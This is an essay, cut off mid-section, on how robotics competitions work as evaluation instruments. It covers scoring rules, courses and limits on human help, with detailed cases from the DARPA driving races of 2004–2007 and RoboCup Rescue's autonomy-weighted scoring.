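# Robotics grand challenges as evaluation instruments: what their scoring, courses and rules on human help rewarded

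## What a robot competition measures and how its rules steer the entrants

A robotics grand challenge is a public competition in which teams bring complete robots to a course the organiser has built, attempt the same tasks within a time limit, and receive points under a published rule book. Prizes for solving a stated problem are much older than robots. Dias, Althoefer and Lima (2016) trace them in *Robot Competitions* to a Spanish reward of 1567 for a way to find longitude at sea. Robot contests multiplied in the 1990s. AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, began its series in 1991, and RoboCup, an international tournament best known for soccer, followed in 1997. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a contest for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert.

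Organisers want robot competitions to train students, entertain the public and build a research community. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) notes that such aims often conflict. A competition's ranking also serves as a measurement, since people take it as evidence of what each robot can do. Whether it deserves that trust depends on the rule book, the course and the number of runs (scored attempts).

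### Why robots were hard to compare

A roboticist who wanted to show progress would typically build a robot, pick a task that suited it, and film the attempt that worked. In *Robot Competitions* (2006), Behnke compared this "proof by video" to proof by example. One filmed success does not show that the robot always works, or that it would work in a slightly less controlled room. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) similarly objects that "my robot worked" leaves out how many times it worked and under what conditions.

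Researchers in computer vision can run rival programs on the same photographs. They can't compare robot arms this way, because an arm's own movements change what it has to deal with next. Simulators can repeat a test exactly, but according to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) they have difficulty reproducing fine-grained physical contact, while tests on real hardware tend to be small, confined to laboratories and not reproducible. The problem is still open. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues) called reliable comparison a common bottleneck in robotics research.

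Behnke's remedy was a common task at a fixed place and time. Because the team no longer chooses the room, the lighting or the hour, its robot has to work on the day, and having worked once before is not enough. Robots also fail in public. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011), in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, count this as a scientific gain, because researchers seldom publish negative results and a competition makes them obvious, even when the cause is unclear.

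A competition also forces teams to integrate their systems, because the robot has to perceive, decide and move in one unbroken run, and a fault in any part can end it. Teams therefore find out which component is weakest, a benefit that Behnke added to his case in *Advancing Robotics Research through Robot Competitions and Challenges* (2017). But outsiders often can't tell why one robot beat another, for example whether the winner had better software or the loser had a bad motor. Behnke conceded this in 2006 and proposed separate tests for subsystems. Taking part is also expensive. *BenchBot* (2020) lists the robot, the engineering and the transport among the barriers, so budget partly determines who enters.

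### Capability, score, validity, reliability

Four terms from the theory of measurement are useful here, and a stair-climbing robot will do to illustrate them.

A *capability* is something a robot can do across a range of conditions, such as climbing stairs in ordinary buildings it has never entered. A *score* is the number the scoring rule assigns to a run. If the rule gives one point for each flight climbed, a robot that stalls on the fourth gets three.

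*Construct validity* is the degree to which the score reflects the capability being tested. If every step on the course has a bright painted edge, a robot that merely follows paint will score as well as one that can recognise stairs, so the score is a poor measure of stair climbing. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. If a robot climbs three flights of a staircase on Friday and none of the same staircase on Saturday, neither day's score alone is good evidence of its ability.

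A test can be reliable and still invalid, since the paint-follower may earn its three points on every run. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out several kinds of evidence for validity. One is coverage, such as whether the course includes spiral stairs and wet stairs or only stairs that are easy to build. Another is prediction, or whether high scorers also do well in real use. Prediction is hard to establish for rescue robots because researchers can't schedule disasters to check the ranking.

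### Few runs, one course

The main statistical objection to competitions is that they produce very little data. At the first RoCKIn competition, a European event for household and factory robots held in Toulouse in 2014, each team could make up to five runs of each household task and three of each factory task, and the best run counted. Amigoni and colleagues defend the best-run rule as a way to award prizes, but as a measurement it overstates the reliability of erratic robots. A robot that completes a task only 40% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. The whole event yielded 76 runs, which Amigoni and colleagues judged too little data for a statistical analysis of the differences between teams.

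Researchers can rarely check the accuracy of an official ranking with physical robots, but they can with simulated ones. Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation leagues*, had every pair of the top eight teams from RoboCup's two-dimensional soccer simulation play about 1,000 games, some 28,000 in all. They then added up how many places each team's official finish was from its place in the more reliable ranking from these games. The total was 12 for both the 2012 and 2013 finals. Perfect agreement would give 0 and random ordering would average 21, so the finals were more than half as far off as a random order. A different format, in which each team played every other once before the placement games, would have reduced the totals to 4 and 6, and RoboCup adopted it for 2014. Hot motors and changing light add further variation with physical robots, so there is little reason to expect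 their rankings to be steadier after as few runs.

RoboCup (2019) gives a rule of thumb in its rescue league rule book: "Ten or more successful repetitions begin to indicate a reliable capability." The word "begin" is rightly cautious, because a robot with a true success rate of 75% will still succeed ten times in a row about one time in eighteen.

More runs on the same course cure only part of the problem. Gläßer and colleagues worked this out for robots that open doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA shelves. Let K be the number of different arrangements and J the number of attempts at each task. Let D stand for how much the robot's true success rate varies between arrangements, and N for the chance variation between attempts at the same one. The variance of the robot's average score is then

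(D + N/J) / K

Running a robot more times on each course (raising J) reduces the chance variation in its score but does not change D, the part that depends on the course. If a competition has only one course (K = 1), the score is therefore an uncertain guide to how the robot would do on a different course, however many times it repeats that one course.

The ranking is more reliable than the individual scores because all entrants face the same course. If a hard course is equally hard for everyone, its difficulty, D, cancels out when one robot's score is subtracted from another's. This is a strong assumption, because rubble does not hinder tracked and wheeled robots equally, so the choice of rubble decides part of the ranking.

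In the experiment behind the formula, Gläßer and colleagues compared Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and Stretch, a robot on wheels, across 568 attempts. On the same arrangements, Spot opened 93% of the drawers and Stretch 58%. But when they compared small, separately drawn sets of arrangements, Stretch could score higher, with 71% on one set to Spot's 65% on another. With six to eight arrangements per robot, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 23 percentage points for drawers and 33 for doors. Detecting differences half as large would take about four times as many arrangements.

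Competition results are therefore strong evidence that a task can be done and decent evidence of large gaps between teams, but weak evidence of how the top few teams rank. Amigoni's classification in *Using Competitions and Simulations for Robotics Experiments* is compatible with this view. He places five competitions on a scale from demonstrations of feasibility to fully controlled experiments, with none at the controlled end.

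### The rule book as an incentive

A competition's rules change the robots it measures, because teams read them months ahead and spend their time on what earns points. Sponsors count on this. Dias and colleagues describe how a prize draws in the entrants' own money and time and shifts the risk of failure from the sponsor to them.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary statistics as targets and found that the statistics stopped tracking inflation. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes Strathern's familiar 1997 wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a robot competition, the score can rise because the robots got better at the intended task, or because teams found ways to earn points that were easier than developing that ability. Usually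 both happen at once, and the final table does not show how much each contributed.

Anderson and colleagues report that teams in RoboCup's league for small wheeled soccer robots came to rely on kicking devices that shoot the ball at great speed from anywhere on the field, and on rotating bars that keep it attached to the robot. Neither has an equivalent in human soccer, and both are easier to build than intelligent play. The devices stayed, partly because matches looked exciting and partly because the teams that had invested in them also had a say in the rules. Teams could also be very exacting about the rules. One co-author recalls repainting the centre lines at two in the morning in 1999, because a team had shown them to be 2 mm too wide and said its vision system could not cope.

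Organisers can discourage specialised shortcuts by changing the course. At HuroCup, a contest for humanoid robots, about half the teams in 2004 detected obstacles with infra-red distance sensors, which the organisers regarded as such a shortcut. The organisers first added holes and gates, which these sensors cannot easily detect, and fewer teams used them. When the organisers banned the sensors in 2009, few teams complained. HuroCup also adds up scores over several events, so a special throwing motor for basketball is just extra weight in the running and lifting events. Anderson and colleagues, who report this, helped to run HuroCup and view it favourably, but it is easy to believe that teams are less drawn to a shortcut that loses them points in other events.

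### Three design choices

Every organiser has to settle three things, and each of them steers the entrants.

**The scoring rule** is the published procedure that turns a run into points and a ranking. *Scoring robotic competitions* (Ferreira, Ferri and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic tension between keeping scoring simple enough for judges to finish soon after the run and producing a meaningful result. RoCKIn ranked robots by the number of goals achieved and broke ties first by penalties, then by time. Under this rule, a robot that repeatedly bumps into furniture but finishes the task ranks above a careful one that misses a single step, so a team that understands the rule will build the bolder robot.

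**The course** is the physical or simulated environment for the run, including its obstacles and tasks. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the organiser specify tasks without dictating the solution, and make them difficult but within reach of the best teams. Teams that have seen the course in advance can rehearse it, so a high score may reflect the rehearsal.

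Rules on **what humans may do during a run** cover every *intervention*, meaning any human act that changes what the robot does, whether by remote command or by touching the machine. The most drastic is a *reset*, in which people pick up, repair or reposition the robot, usually for a penalty in time or points. Some organisers also impose *degraded communications* by delaying signals between operator and robot, reducing the bandwidth or cutting the link, so that constant steering becomes impractical.

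### From teleoperation to autonomy

Human help comes in degrees. In *teleoperation*, a person steers the robot remotely, moment by moment. In *supervised autonomy*, the robot acts by itself while a person sets goals, corrects it or takes over at times. In *autonomy*, the robot chooses and carries out its actions without commands from a person during the stretch being scored. It matters which stretch is scored, because a robot may drive itself down a corridor and then wait for someone to guide its arm to the door handle. These categories can also overlap. According to *Robocup Rules 2011* (2011), from the US standards agency NIST, all missions in the rescue league ran by remote teleoperation, but teams also demonstrated autonomous behaviours that assisted the operator.

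When a person helps control the robot, the score measures the robot, the operator and the interface together. In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remote-controlled robots that ended in 2022, judges operated the robots after at most an hour of training, so a team could not make up for a clumsy interface with a pilot who had practised for months. Human help also affects the reliability of the results. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists human intervention, hardware and calibration among the sources of variation in tests on real robots.

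RoboCup Rescue's virtual and physical robot leagues drew opposite criticisms over how their rules treated human help. In 2006 the virtual league deducted points for reliance on human operators. Thornburg and Thomas (2007), in *The scoring procedure for a competitive research competition*, concluded that this penalty overemphasised full autonomy and that the scoring as a whole might favour strategies unsuited to a real rescue. Anderson and colleagues objected that the physical league gave teams too little reason to pursue autonomy, because most relied on teleoperation and had no interest in rules that would put them at a disadvantage. Both criticisms can be right, because a rescue service wants victims found whoever steers, while a researcher in artificial intelligence wants to know what the robot can do alone. A single score can serve both only if the organiser records what the operator and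 the robot each did.

### The seven cases

- **DARPA's driving races** (2004, 2005 and 2007): driverless vehicles in the desert and then in urban traffic.
- **RoboCup Rescue** (since 2001): robots that search for simulated disaster victims.
- **The DARPA Robotics Challenge** (trials in 2013, finals in 2015): robots that carry out disaster-response tasks with remote operators.
- **euRathlon** (2013 to 2015): European emergency-response trials on land, at sea and in the air.
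- **The DARPA Subterranean Challenge** (2018 to 2021): robot teams that explore tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces.
- **The DARPA Triage Challenge** (events from 2024): robots and sensors that help medics to assess casualties.
- **The AI Cyber Challenge** (2023 to 2025): a DARPA competition without robots, in which software finds and repairs security flaws in other software.

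## The DARPA desert races of 2004 and 2005 and the Urban Challenge of 2007

DARPA's first two driving races had a simple scoring rule. The fastest vehicle to finish a desert course within ten hours won the entire prize, and the others won nothing, however far they got. Once officials had started a vehicle, its team could not steer or touch it. DARPA held the third race, in 2007, on the streets of a disused air base, with other cars on the road and officials penalising bad driving.

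| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | about 60 miles of streets with traffic |
| Applicants | more than 100 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that completed the course | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Winner | none | Stanford | Carnegie Mellon |
| Top prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

### One prize for the fastest finisher

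Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) said it offered a prize partly to reach inventors who were not already researching such vehicles.

The February 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* for the first race defined the winner as the vehicle with the least "corrected time", meaning the time from the start signal to the finish line, plus or minus any penalties and credits. Each team was to supply a safety vehicle with a judge on board. In April a new version set the time limit at ten hours and made DARPA, which had no stake in any vehicle's result, responsible for overseeing the vehicles and for the emergency stop, a radio switch that halts a vehicle from a distance.

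On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles competed in the Mojave Desert. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about seven miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. One vehicle hit a fence, another reversed after encountering sagebrush, and a few never moved. Under the prize rule all 15 had the same result, so only the distances they covered distinguished them. Team Overbot (2005), a team preparing for the second race, counted only three vehicles that had gone more than five miles.

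DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005. Stanford's car, Stanley, won with an average speed of 19.1 mph. Carnegie Mellon's two entries, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, followed at 18.6 and 18.2 mph, and the Gray Team from Louisiana averaged 17.5. DARPA gives Stanley's time as 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. (The Stanford team's own figure is 50 seconds longer.)

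Officials stopped the fifth finisher, a truck called TerraMax, at sunset after about 80 miles to protect the crew driving behind it, and let it continue the next morning. At its average speed of 10.2 mph, the course took almost 13 hours of driving, so it could not have won the prize even as the only finisher.

Most of the field did much worse. The median vehicle, twelfth of the 23, covered 26 miles, a fifth of the route. DARPA had already narrowed 195 applicants to these 23 by visiting 118 of them and inviting 43 to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway.

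DARPA credited 19 months of progress for the improvement from 5% of the route in 2004 to a complete run in 2005. Some of the improvement may be due to the course, since the 2005 route was different and ten miles shorter. Pippine, Strauss and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)*, a review of ten years of such events, that organisers are tempted to adjust the difficulty so that more teams finish. But an easier course is unlikely to explain much of the difference between 7 miles and 132.

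DARPA also influenced what teams built by what it told them about the course. Before both races, it announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the whole route. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the Stanford team therefore treated the race as a software problem. The team based its vehicle, Stanley, on a standard Volkswagen Touareg and concentrated on its driving software. DARPA later agreed that all the 2005 vehicles had been mechanically capable of finishing and that the event was largely "a software race".

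### What the route file contained

Teams first learned the exact 2005 route two hours before the start, when each received a CD with the route file. DARPA had barred them from the area since 29 July. It also limited what teams knew about the course in later events such as the Subterranean Challenge.

The file listed 2,935 points by latitude and longitude, with a corridor width and a speed limit for each stretch. The points averaged about 72 metres apart over the 132 miles and were closer together in bends. The corridor was 3 to 30 metres wide, and a vehicle that strayed far outside it risked disqualification. Thrun and colleagues report speed limits from 5 to 50 mph, while DARPA reports 10 to 40 mph.

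With this file on board, a vehicle did not have to work out which valley to cross or which track to follow. Thrun and colleagues concluded that the race was mainly a test of finding the road at speed and avoiding obstacles. This was still demanding, because the route had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, and in many places a vehicle that left the centre soon sank into soft sand.

The speed limits also narrowed the range of possible scores. The minimum time was about six hours, for a vehicle driving at the limits throughout, and anyone over ten hours was out of contention. Stanley finished less than an hour above the minimum. For 68.2% of the distance, its speed followed limits calculated before the race, either DARPA's own or the safe speed for a bend. Its sensors slowed it further on the remaining 31.8%.

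Stanford's preparation of the file took a laptop about 20 seconds, with no human editing. The program added points where the route curved, then shifted them to smooth the path while keeping it inside the corridor. It fitted a continuous curve through the result. Finally it gave each point the lowest of three speeds: DARPA's limit, the highest speed that still left room to brake for what came next, and the highest safe speed for the bend. For the bend, the program capped the sideways acceleration, a, at 0.75 metres per second squared. In a curve of radius r, the highest allowed speed is then

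v = √(a × r)

For a bend with a radius of 50 metres, this gives a speed of 6.1 metres per second, or about 14 mph. The low cap left the car enough grip to swerve around an obstacle in mid-bend.

### Human planners and learned perception

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team used the two hours differently. For the 2004 race it had mapped some 50,000 square miles around the race corridor, and a planning program and a group of human experts used the map to produce a safe route. The team planned ahead again in 2005. In *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) divide the work into detailing the path, setting speeds, adding knowledge of the terrain and verifying the result. They point out that good human drivers choose their line through a bend and slow down for rough ground they know is coming, which robots could not yet do without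 preplanning.

DARPA's rules banned human control only from the start line onward. In the hours before the run, a person could study a map and lower the vehicle's planned speed for a dangerous bend. This did not count as an intervention, so a vehicle that slowed there during the run still counted as fully autonomous.

Stanford relied more on what the car could perceive for itself. Five laser scanners on the roof measured the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. The software could mark an obstacle wherever two neighbouring points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres, but this simple method made errors because the car pitched and rolled. An error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt was enough to produce a false obstacle across the road. On a set of test data, the method classed 12.6% of the drivable ground as obstacle.

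The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two laser measurements of the same spot, so its software treated a height difference as less certain when that time was longer and marked an obstacle only when the evidence was strong enough. To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the wheels as drivable and strips to either side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings to fit these labels. The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell to 0.002%.

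The lasers' range allowed safe driving only up to about 25 mph, but the team expected to need 35, so it used a camera to see farther. The software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found drivable, learned its colours, and searched the rest of the image for similar ones, often as far as 70 metres away. It kept relearning during the race, so the car could adapt within a second when it moved from tarmac to grass. Colour was too unreliable for steering, so the camera affected only speed. If it found no clear corridor extending 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 mph.

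Stanley also drew on human skill, through the labelled driving and a rule for rough ground that the team fitted to a human driver's speeds. This knowledge applied to desert roads in general, whereas the Red Team's planners added knowledge about one particular road. The difference would matter a great deal to someone who wants a vehicle for unmapped country, but it did not count under DARPA's rule. The two approaches finished within about 5% of each other in average speed.

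Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes without the camera, which might have put it behind Sandstorm. Learned vision may therefore have decided who won the $2 million prize. The estimate is the winning team's own, and the race included no run by Stanley without the camera to check it against.

There is some reason to suspect that vehicles in 2004 could compete by following the points in the file, without perceiving the road. Team Overbot reported in its slides that another entrant, Team DAD, had privately admitted to simply following the centre line between the points as precisely as it could. Team DAD was among the better performers that year. Team Overbot also described manual planning as not much help, because Carnegie Mellon's vehicle crashed three times in eight miles despite it. This is a rival's account and partly hearsay, but it is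 consistent with how short the runs were.

In 2005, however, the score did reflect perception, at least on the hardest stretch. This was Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow road with a sheer drop on one side, which the vehicles had to descend near the end of the route. The corridor in the file lined up badly with the real road there, and Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. Thrun and colleagues suspect that following the corridor's centre line would have been fatal in many places.

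The 2005 race did not test driving in traffic. When a faster vehicle caught up with a slower one, officials paused the slower one so that the other could drive around it as a stationary obstacle. The race also required little ability to identify objects, and Stanley's software could not tell tall grass from rocks. The team left the radar switched off, partly because its computer connection had caused trouble in qualifying and partly because large obstacles seemed unlikely in the fast sections. This would have been a worse decision on a course with more abandoned vehicles, which the radar detected well.

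### How much a single race could establish

The Stanford team tracked its progress by the average distance the car drove before a person had to take over. This was about one mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, a car that averages M miles between them completes a course of L miles with probability

e^(−L/M)

If M is 20 miles, the chance of completing 132 miles is about one in 700. Nearly all of the work between July and October therefore had to go into making failures rarer.

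Just before the qualifying event, Stanley drove 418 miles without a failure, but its reliability was still quite uncertain. A car that fails every 140 miles on average has about a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure, and it would complete the race only 39% of the time. DARPA ran the race once, which added only 132 miles of evidence. Repeating it would have been expensive, since the 2005 event cost about $7.8 million on top of the prize and needed more than 200 staff in its last two weeks.

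Stanley's run also involved some luck. Its laser data stalled 17 times for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds, mostly between miles 22 and 35. The delays put phantom obstacles on the car's map, and the car swerved sharply four times to avoid them. Once it drove onto the bank beside the road. Thrun and colleagues say the car was never in danger, because the bank was drivable, but a similar swerve in Beer Bottle Pass could have ended the run.

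Officials also paused Stanley twice, for a total of 9 minutes and 20 seconds, to keep it away from H1ghlander. That is nearly as long as its winning margin, so how timekeepers treat pauses can decide the order of the top two.

DARPA had some repeated measurements because the vehicles had already driven a 2.5-mile test course at the speedway several times. It called performance there and in the desert "highly correlated", though its report gives no coefficient. There were exceptions, such as Mojavaton, which was the first vehicle to try the speedway course and completed it on its first attempt, but drove only 23 miles in the race.

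### Maps, missions and traffic law in 2007

Thrun and colleagues named traffic as the most important problem the desert race left unsolved. DARPA addressed it in the Urban Challenge, held on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Urban Challenge* (2006) said that driverless vehicles would carry out simulated military supply missions over 60 miles in under six hours. They had to obey traffic law while merging, crossing busy intersections and avoiding obstacles.

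This time DARPA divided the route information into two files. The road-network file gave the positions of roads, lanes, intersections and parking spaces, much like the map in a car's navigation system. According to DARPA, teams received it on 1 November, two days before the race, but Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) write in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* that teams received it 24 hours before. The mission file listed the checkpoints a vehicle had to visit, and teams got it only five minutes before launch.

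People could thus study the streets but had no time to plan the route. DARPA said this created "a truly autonomous driving test", which is a slight overstatement. Cornell's team, for example, added hand-drawn lanes to the map of open areas so that its car could treat them like roads. But the software had to choose the route between checkpoints and find another way when a road was blocked, whereas in the desert races DARPA had supplied the route in a file.

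Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached the eight-day qualifying event, which had three test areas. In Area A, vehicles merged into and out of a tight circuit of two-way traffic. In Area B, a 2.8-mile course, they had to stay in lane, steer between parked cars and obstacles, and park in an assigned space. In Area C, they took turns at four-way stops and found new routes around roadblocks. Separate tests like these, which Behnke had recommended the year before, make it easier to see where a robot is weak. Robots hit only one of the human-driven traffic cars in the eight days.

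Eleven teams qualified for the final. Their robots shared the streets with 30 Ford Tauruses, which professionals drove to add traffic, and with official chase cars, one behind each robot. The person in the chase car could pause and resume the robot by radio or, in extreme cases, shut off its engine. Each robot had three missions to complete, and its team could recover and reposition it between them.

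Officials around the course noted unsafe or mistaken driving and converted it into time penalties. This keeps the ranking on a single scale, but the organiser has to decide how many minutes to add for a near miss. Lenient penalties favour fast, careless vehicles, while very strict ones favour a vehicle that waits at every junction. Pippine and colleagues warn of this sensitivity when they write that small rule changes can have unintended consequences.

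Officials removed vehicles for the worst driving. By mid-morning, almost half the field was out. Officials stopped TerraMax just before it would have driven into a building, and they removed the University of Central Florida's car after it left the road and entered a carport.

Six vehicles finished. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 pm, with a run time of just over four hours, and Boss, from Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing team, arrived a minute later. Because the vehicles had started one by one, the first to arrive was not necessarily the fastest. Officials reviewed run times and infractions overnight and declared Boss the winner the next morning. Stanford came second, and DARPA's *Gallery* of the event lists VictorTango, the Virginia Tech team, in third place. The cars from MIT, Cornell and the Ben Franklin Racing Team also completed the course.

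### The MIT–Cornell collision

Fletcher and colleagues searched the race webcast and vehicle logs for moments when robots came too close to each other. They found seven, including two collisions. MIT's car, Talos, was involved in five of them but still finished the race.

Officials caused one of these near misses. They paused a car called Knight Rider just after it had changed lanes, so that its chase car could catch up. They expected the robot behind it, Ben, to drive past in the other lane. But Ben had already checked that there was space and begun to move over, so the stopped car was now in its path. A second pause prevented a crash. The chase drivers' switch made the race safer, but it also put the robots in situations no ordinary driver would have created.

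The best-documented incident occurred about four and a half hours into the race, when MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed while turning onto the same road. Both cars suffered only scrapes. The two teams combined their logs and worked out what each car's software had been doing. Although they were investigating their own cars, they wrote frankly about the faults on both sides.

Skynet reached the turn first. Its software had drawn the lane by joining the map's points with straight lines, which left a very narrow strip at this sharp corner with concrete barriers along one side. Small measurement errors were enough to make the turn look impossible, so the car kept braking. Then a phantom obstacle appeared for about two seconds, and the software classified the road as blocked and backed the car up by one length. When the turn still looked impossible, the software began ignoring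 lane boundaries. Its designers had prohibited a second reversal to prevent an endless loop, so the car waited.

Talos should have been queuing behind Skynet's chase car. A bug in Talos's map made the lane 3 metres too wide, so Talos drove past the chase car and began to pass Skynet. Just then, Skynet's software calculated that the turn was possible again, and Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres per second.

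Talos's software counted an object as moving only if its speed exceeded 3 metres per second, so the planner treated Skynet as a group of fixed objects and did not predict where it would go next. Talos turned right to enter its lane, directly across Skynet's path. Its planner ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before the impact, and DARPA's pause came 0.4 seconds before it, both too late to prevent the collision.

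The threshold of 3 metres per second was deliberate. The visible part of a wall changes as a car drives along, which can make the wall appear to move, so a lower threshold would have put many nonexistent vehicles on the map. Skynet's software had the opposite weakness, since it tried to assign every sensor reading to an object and sometimes produced one that wasn't there. Fletcher and colleagues regard most of the causes as hard trade-offs of this kind, with the lane-width bug as the exception.

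Earlier tests had also shaped the cars' behaviour. Until DARPA's visit to MIT in June 2007, Talos's software tried to identify which objects were vehicles. In one run it briefly stopped detecting a waiting car, classed it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and went ahead out of turn. MIT then switched to the simpler division into moving and fixed objects, which could not represent a car that had stopped but was about to drive on.

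Area A had a similar effect. It rewarded vehicles for getting into their lane quickly, because oncoming traffic and concrete barriers left little time. Both cars in the collision had software tuned for this, but they met on a one-way road with no oncoming traffic, where the hurry was unnecessary and contributed to the crash. The teams had prepared well for the qualifying test, without trying to cheat it, but part of what they learned was wrong for that road.

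Moving traffic required drivers to guess what others were about to do, a problem that neither desert race could have revealed. People treat a stopped car with its engine running differently from a parked one. One chase driver drove over the kerb to avoid passing in front of Skynet while it was paused, although there was enough room on the road. The drivers of the Tauruses could not make eye contact with a robot, so they began watching its front wheels for signs of where it would go. The robots' software mostly worked with positions and speeds, which reveal little about a stationary car.

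### From the air base to city streets

The Urban Challenge left out much of what makes city driving difficult. DARPA's account of the tests and the description by Fletcher and colleagues mention cars, barriers, roadblocks and parking spaces, but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Vehicles did not have to spot stop signs because the map marked the stop lines. Nothing came close to highway speed, as sixty miles in just over four hours is an average of less than 15 mph. The weather was fine, the streets were closed to the public, and the human drivers were professionals in cars with safety cages.

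Even so, driverless cars did follow. R&D World reports that autonomous vehicles now drive on city streets from Austin and San Francisco to Shanghai, and that companies including Waymo and Tesla are counting on the technology for networks of driverless taxis. The races helped by bringing people and equipment together. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project, later Waymo, in 2009. Team DAD brought a rotating laser scanner with 64 sensors to the 2005 race. By 2007 the company behind the team, Velodyne, was selling a 64-laser model, and MIT had one on Talos.

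The best-known use of technology from the races is in civilian taxis, but the military, which had paid for the races, also benefited. Oshkosh, the owner of TerraMax, transferred technology from its desert truck to an unmanned army cargo vehicle, which it demonstrated in January 2006.

The races may not have brought driverless cars any sooner, because carmakers and universities were already working on automated driving. They showed that the task was feasible, but they were a poor guide to how much work remained. More than a decade passed after 2007 before companies sold rides to the public with nobody at the wheel.

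If all 11 finalists in the Urban Challenge had completed the course, they would have driven about 660 miles in total. They drove less than that, and robots still hit each other twice, even though a supervisor followed each one. That is at least one collision for every 330 miles, a distance the average American motorist drives in less than two weeks. A taxi company needs evidence about accidents that are thousands of times rarer, which a six-hour race cannot provide.

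## RoboCup Rescue: repeatable test lanes and extra points for autonomy

RoboCup Rescue tests robots in many short trials instead of one long race. It has held a championship almost every year since 2001 for robots that search damaged buildings. Usually, an operator steers the robot from a screen and cannot see it directly. The organisers have repeatedly changed how much this human help affects a team's score. Under the 2003 formula, using a single operator reduced a team's points by three quarters. The 2026 rules offer 15 times as many points for crossing an obstacle lane autonomously as for crossing it under remote control.

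### NIST's coloured arenas

NIST, the US standards agency, supplied the first courses. AAAI's rescue contest used its test arenas from 2000, and RoboCup's did from 2001. *Evolution of a Performance Metric for Urban Search and Rescue Robots (2003)*, by Jacoff, Weiss and Messina of NIST, describes yellow, orange and red areas that were progressively harder to cross, with mazes, raised floors, overturned furniture and rubble.

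The robots searched for clothed mannequins that gave off body heat and sometimes moved, moaned or released carbon dioxide. The organisers placed these victims in roughly the proportions seen in real earthquakes: 50% on the surface, 30% lightly trapped, 15% in voids and 5% entombed. In this respect at least, the course represented the real task fairly well, because a team that searched only the open floor would miss about the same share of victims as in a real collapse.

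### Dividing by the number of operators

In 2003 each mission lasted 20 minutes. A team's score for each coloured area was

W × (V − P) / (1 + N)²

V is the number of points earned for victims, up to 50 each. A team could earn 20 for mapping the victim's surroundings and position, 15 for recognising signs of life, 10 for reading a tag near the victim and 5 for working out how the victim was trapped. P is the sum of penalties, from 5 points for a light bump to 20 for hurting a victim or causing a further collapse. W is 1 in the red area, 0.75 in the orange and 0.5 in the yellow. N is the number of people who entered the operator station during the mission, plus one for a reset.

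Because the divisor was squared, a team with one operator kept a quarter of its points, a team with two kept a ninth, and a team with three kept a sixteenth. Adding a second operator therefore raised a team's score only if the team collected more than 2.25 times as many points. The published averages match this form of the formula. The best team at the RoboCup event in Padua earned about 60 weighted points per mission with one operator, and its average score was 15.1, about a quarter of that.

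The divisor could also change the order of the teams. In Padua, Team E earned about 37 weighted points per mission and Team B about 30. But Team E averaged 1.6 operators and 0.6 resets, while Team B had one operator and no resets, so Team E's average score was 5.0 and Team B's was 7.6. A rescue service with a second operator to spare might well have preferred Team E.

Removing the only operator reduced the divisor from four to one, which gave the formula an *autonomy multiplier* of 4:1. This is the factor by which a rule book raises the points for a task done without an operator. Four of the 18 teams that entered the two 2003 contests tried full autonomy, two in Padua and two at AAAI's event in Acapulco. Their robots explored parts of the yellow area but produced no maps showing victims, and Jacoff and colleagues report that they scored poorly. The two in Acapulco scored zero in every mission,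 so the multiplier made no difference to their scores.

The Padua winners, from Brno University of Technology, concentrated on the operator's interface. The operator drove with a joystick and wore goggles that turned the robot's cameras whenever the operator looked around. In Acapulco, the winning operator could choose any level of control at any moment, from full teleoperation to full autonomy. This made narrow passages easier but earned no direct credit under the scoring formula, which still counted the operator in full.

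Mapping was the only area where the rules gave extra points for partial autonomy. An automatically generated map earned 10 points per victim for quality, compared with 1 for a hand-drawn map. Only one team in Padua, from the International University Bremen, mapped automatically. It won a technical award, but the extra points were not quite enough to put it in the top three.

### Victims that only autonomous robots could score

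By 2011 the league had dropped the formula. Under RoboCupRescue Robot League's *Rules 2011.2* (2011), every victim was worth about the same, whether a robot found it autonomously or by remote control. The league encouraged autonomy by reserving some victims for autonomous robots.

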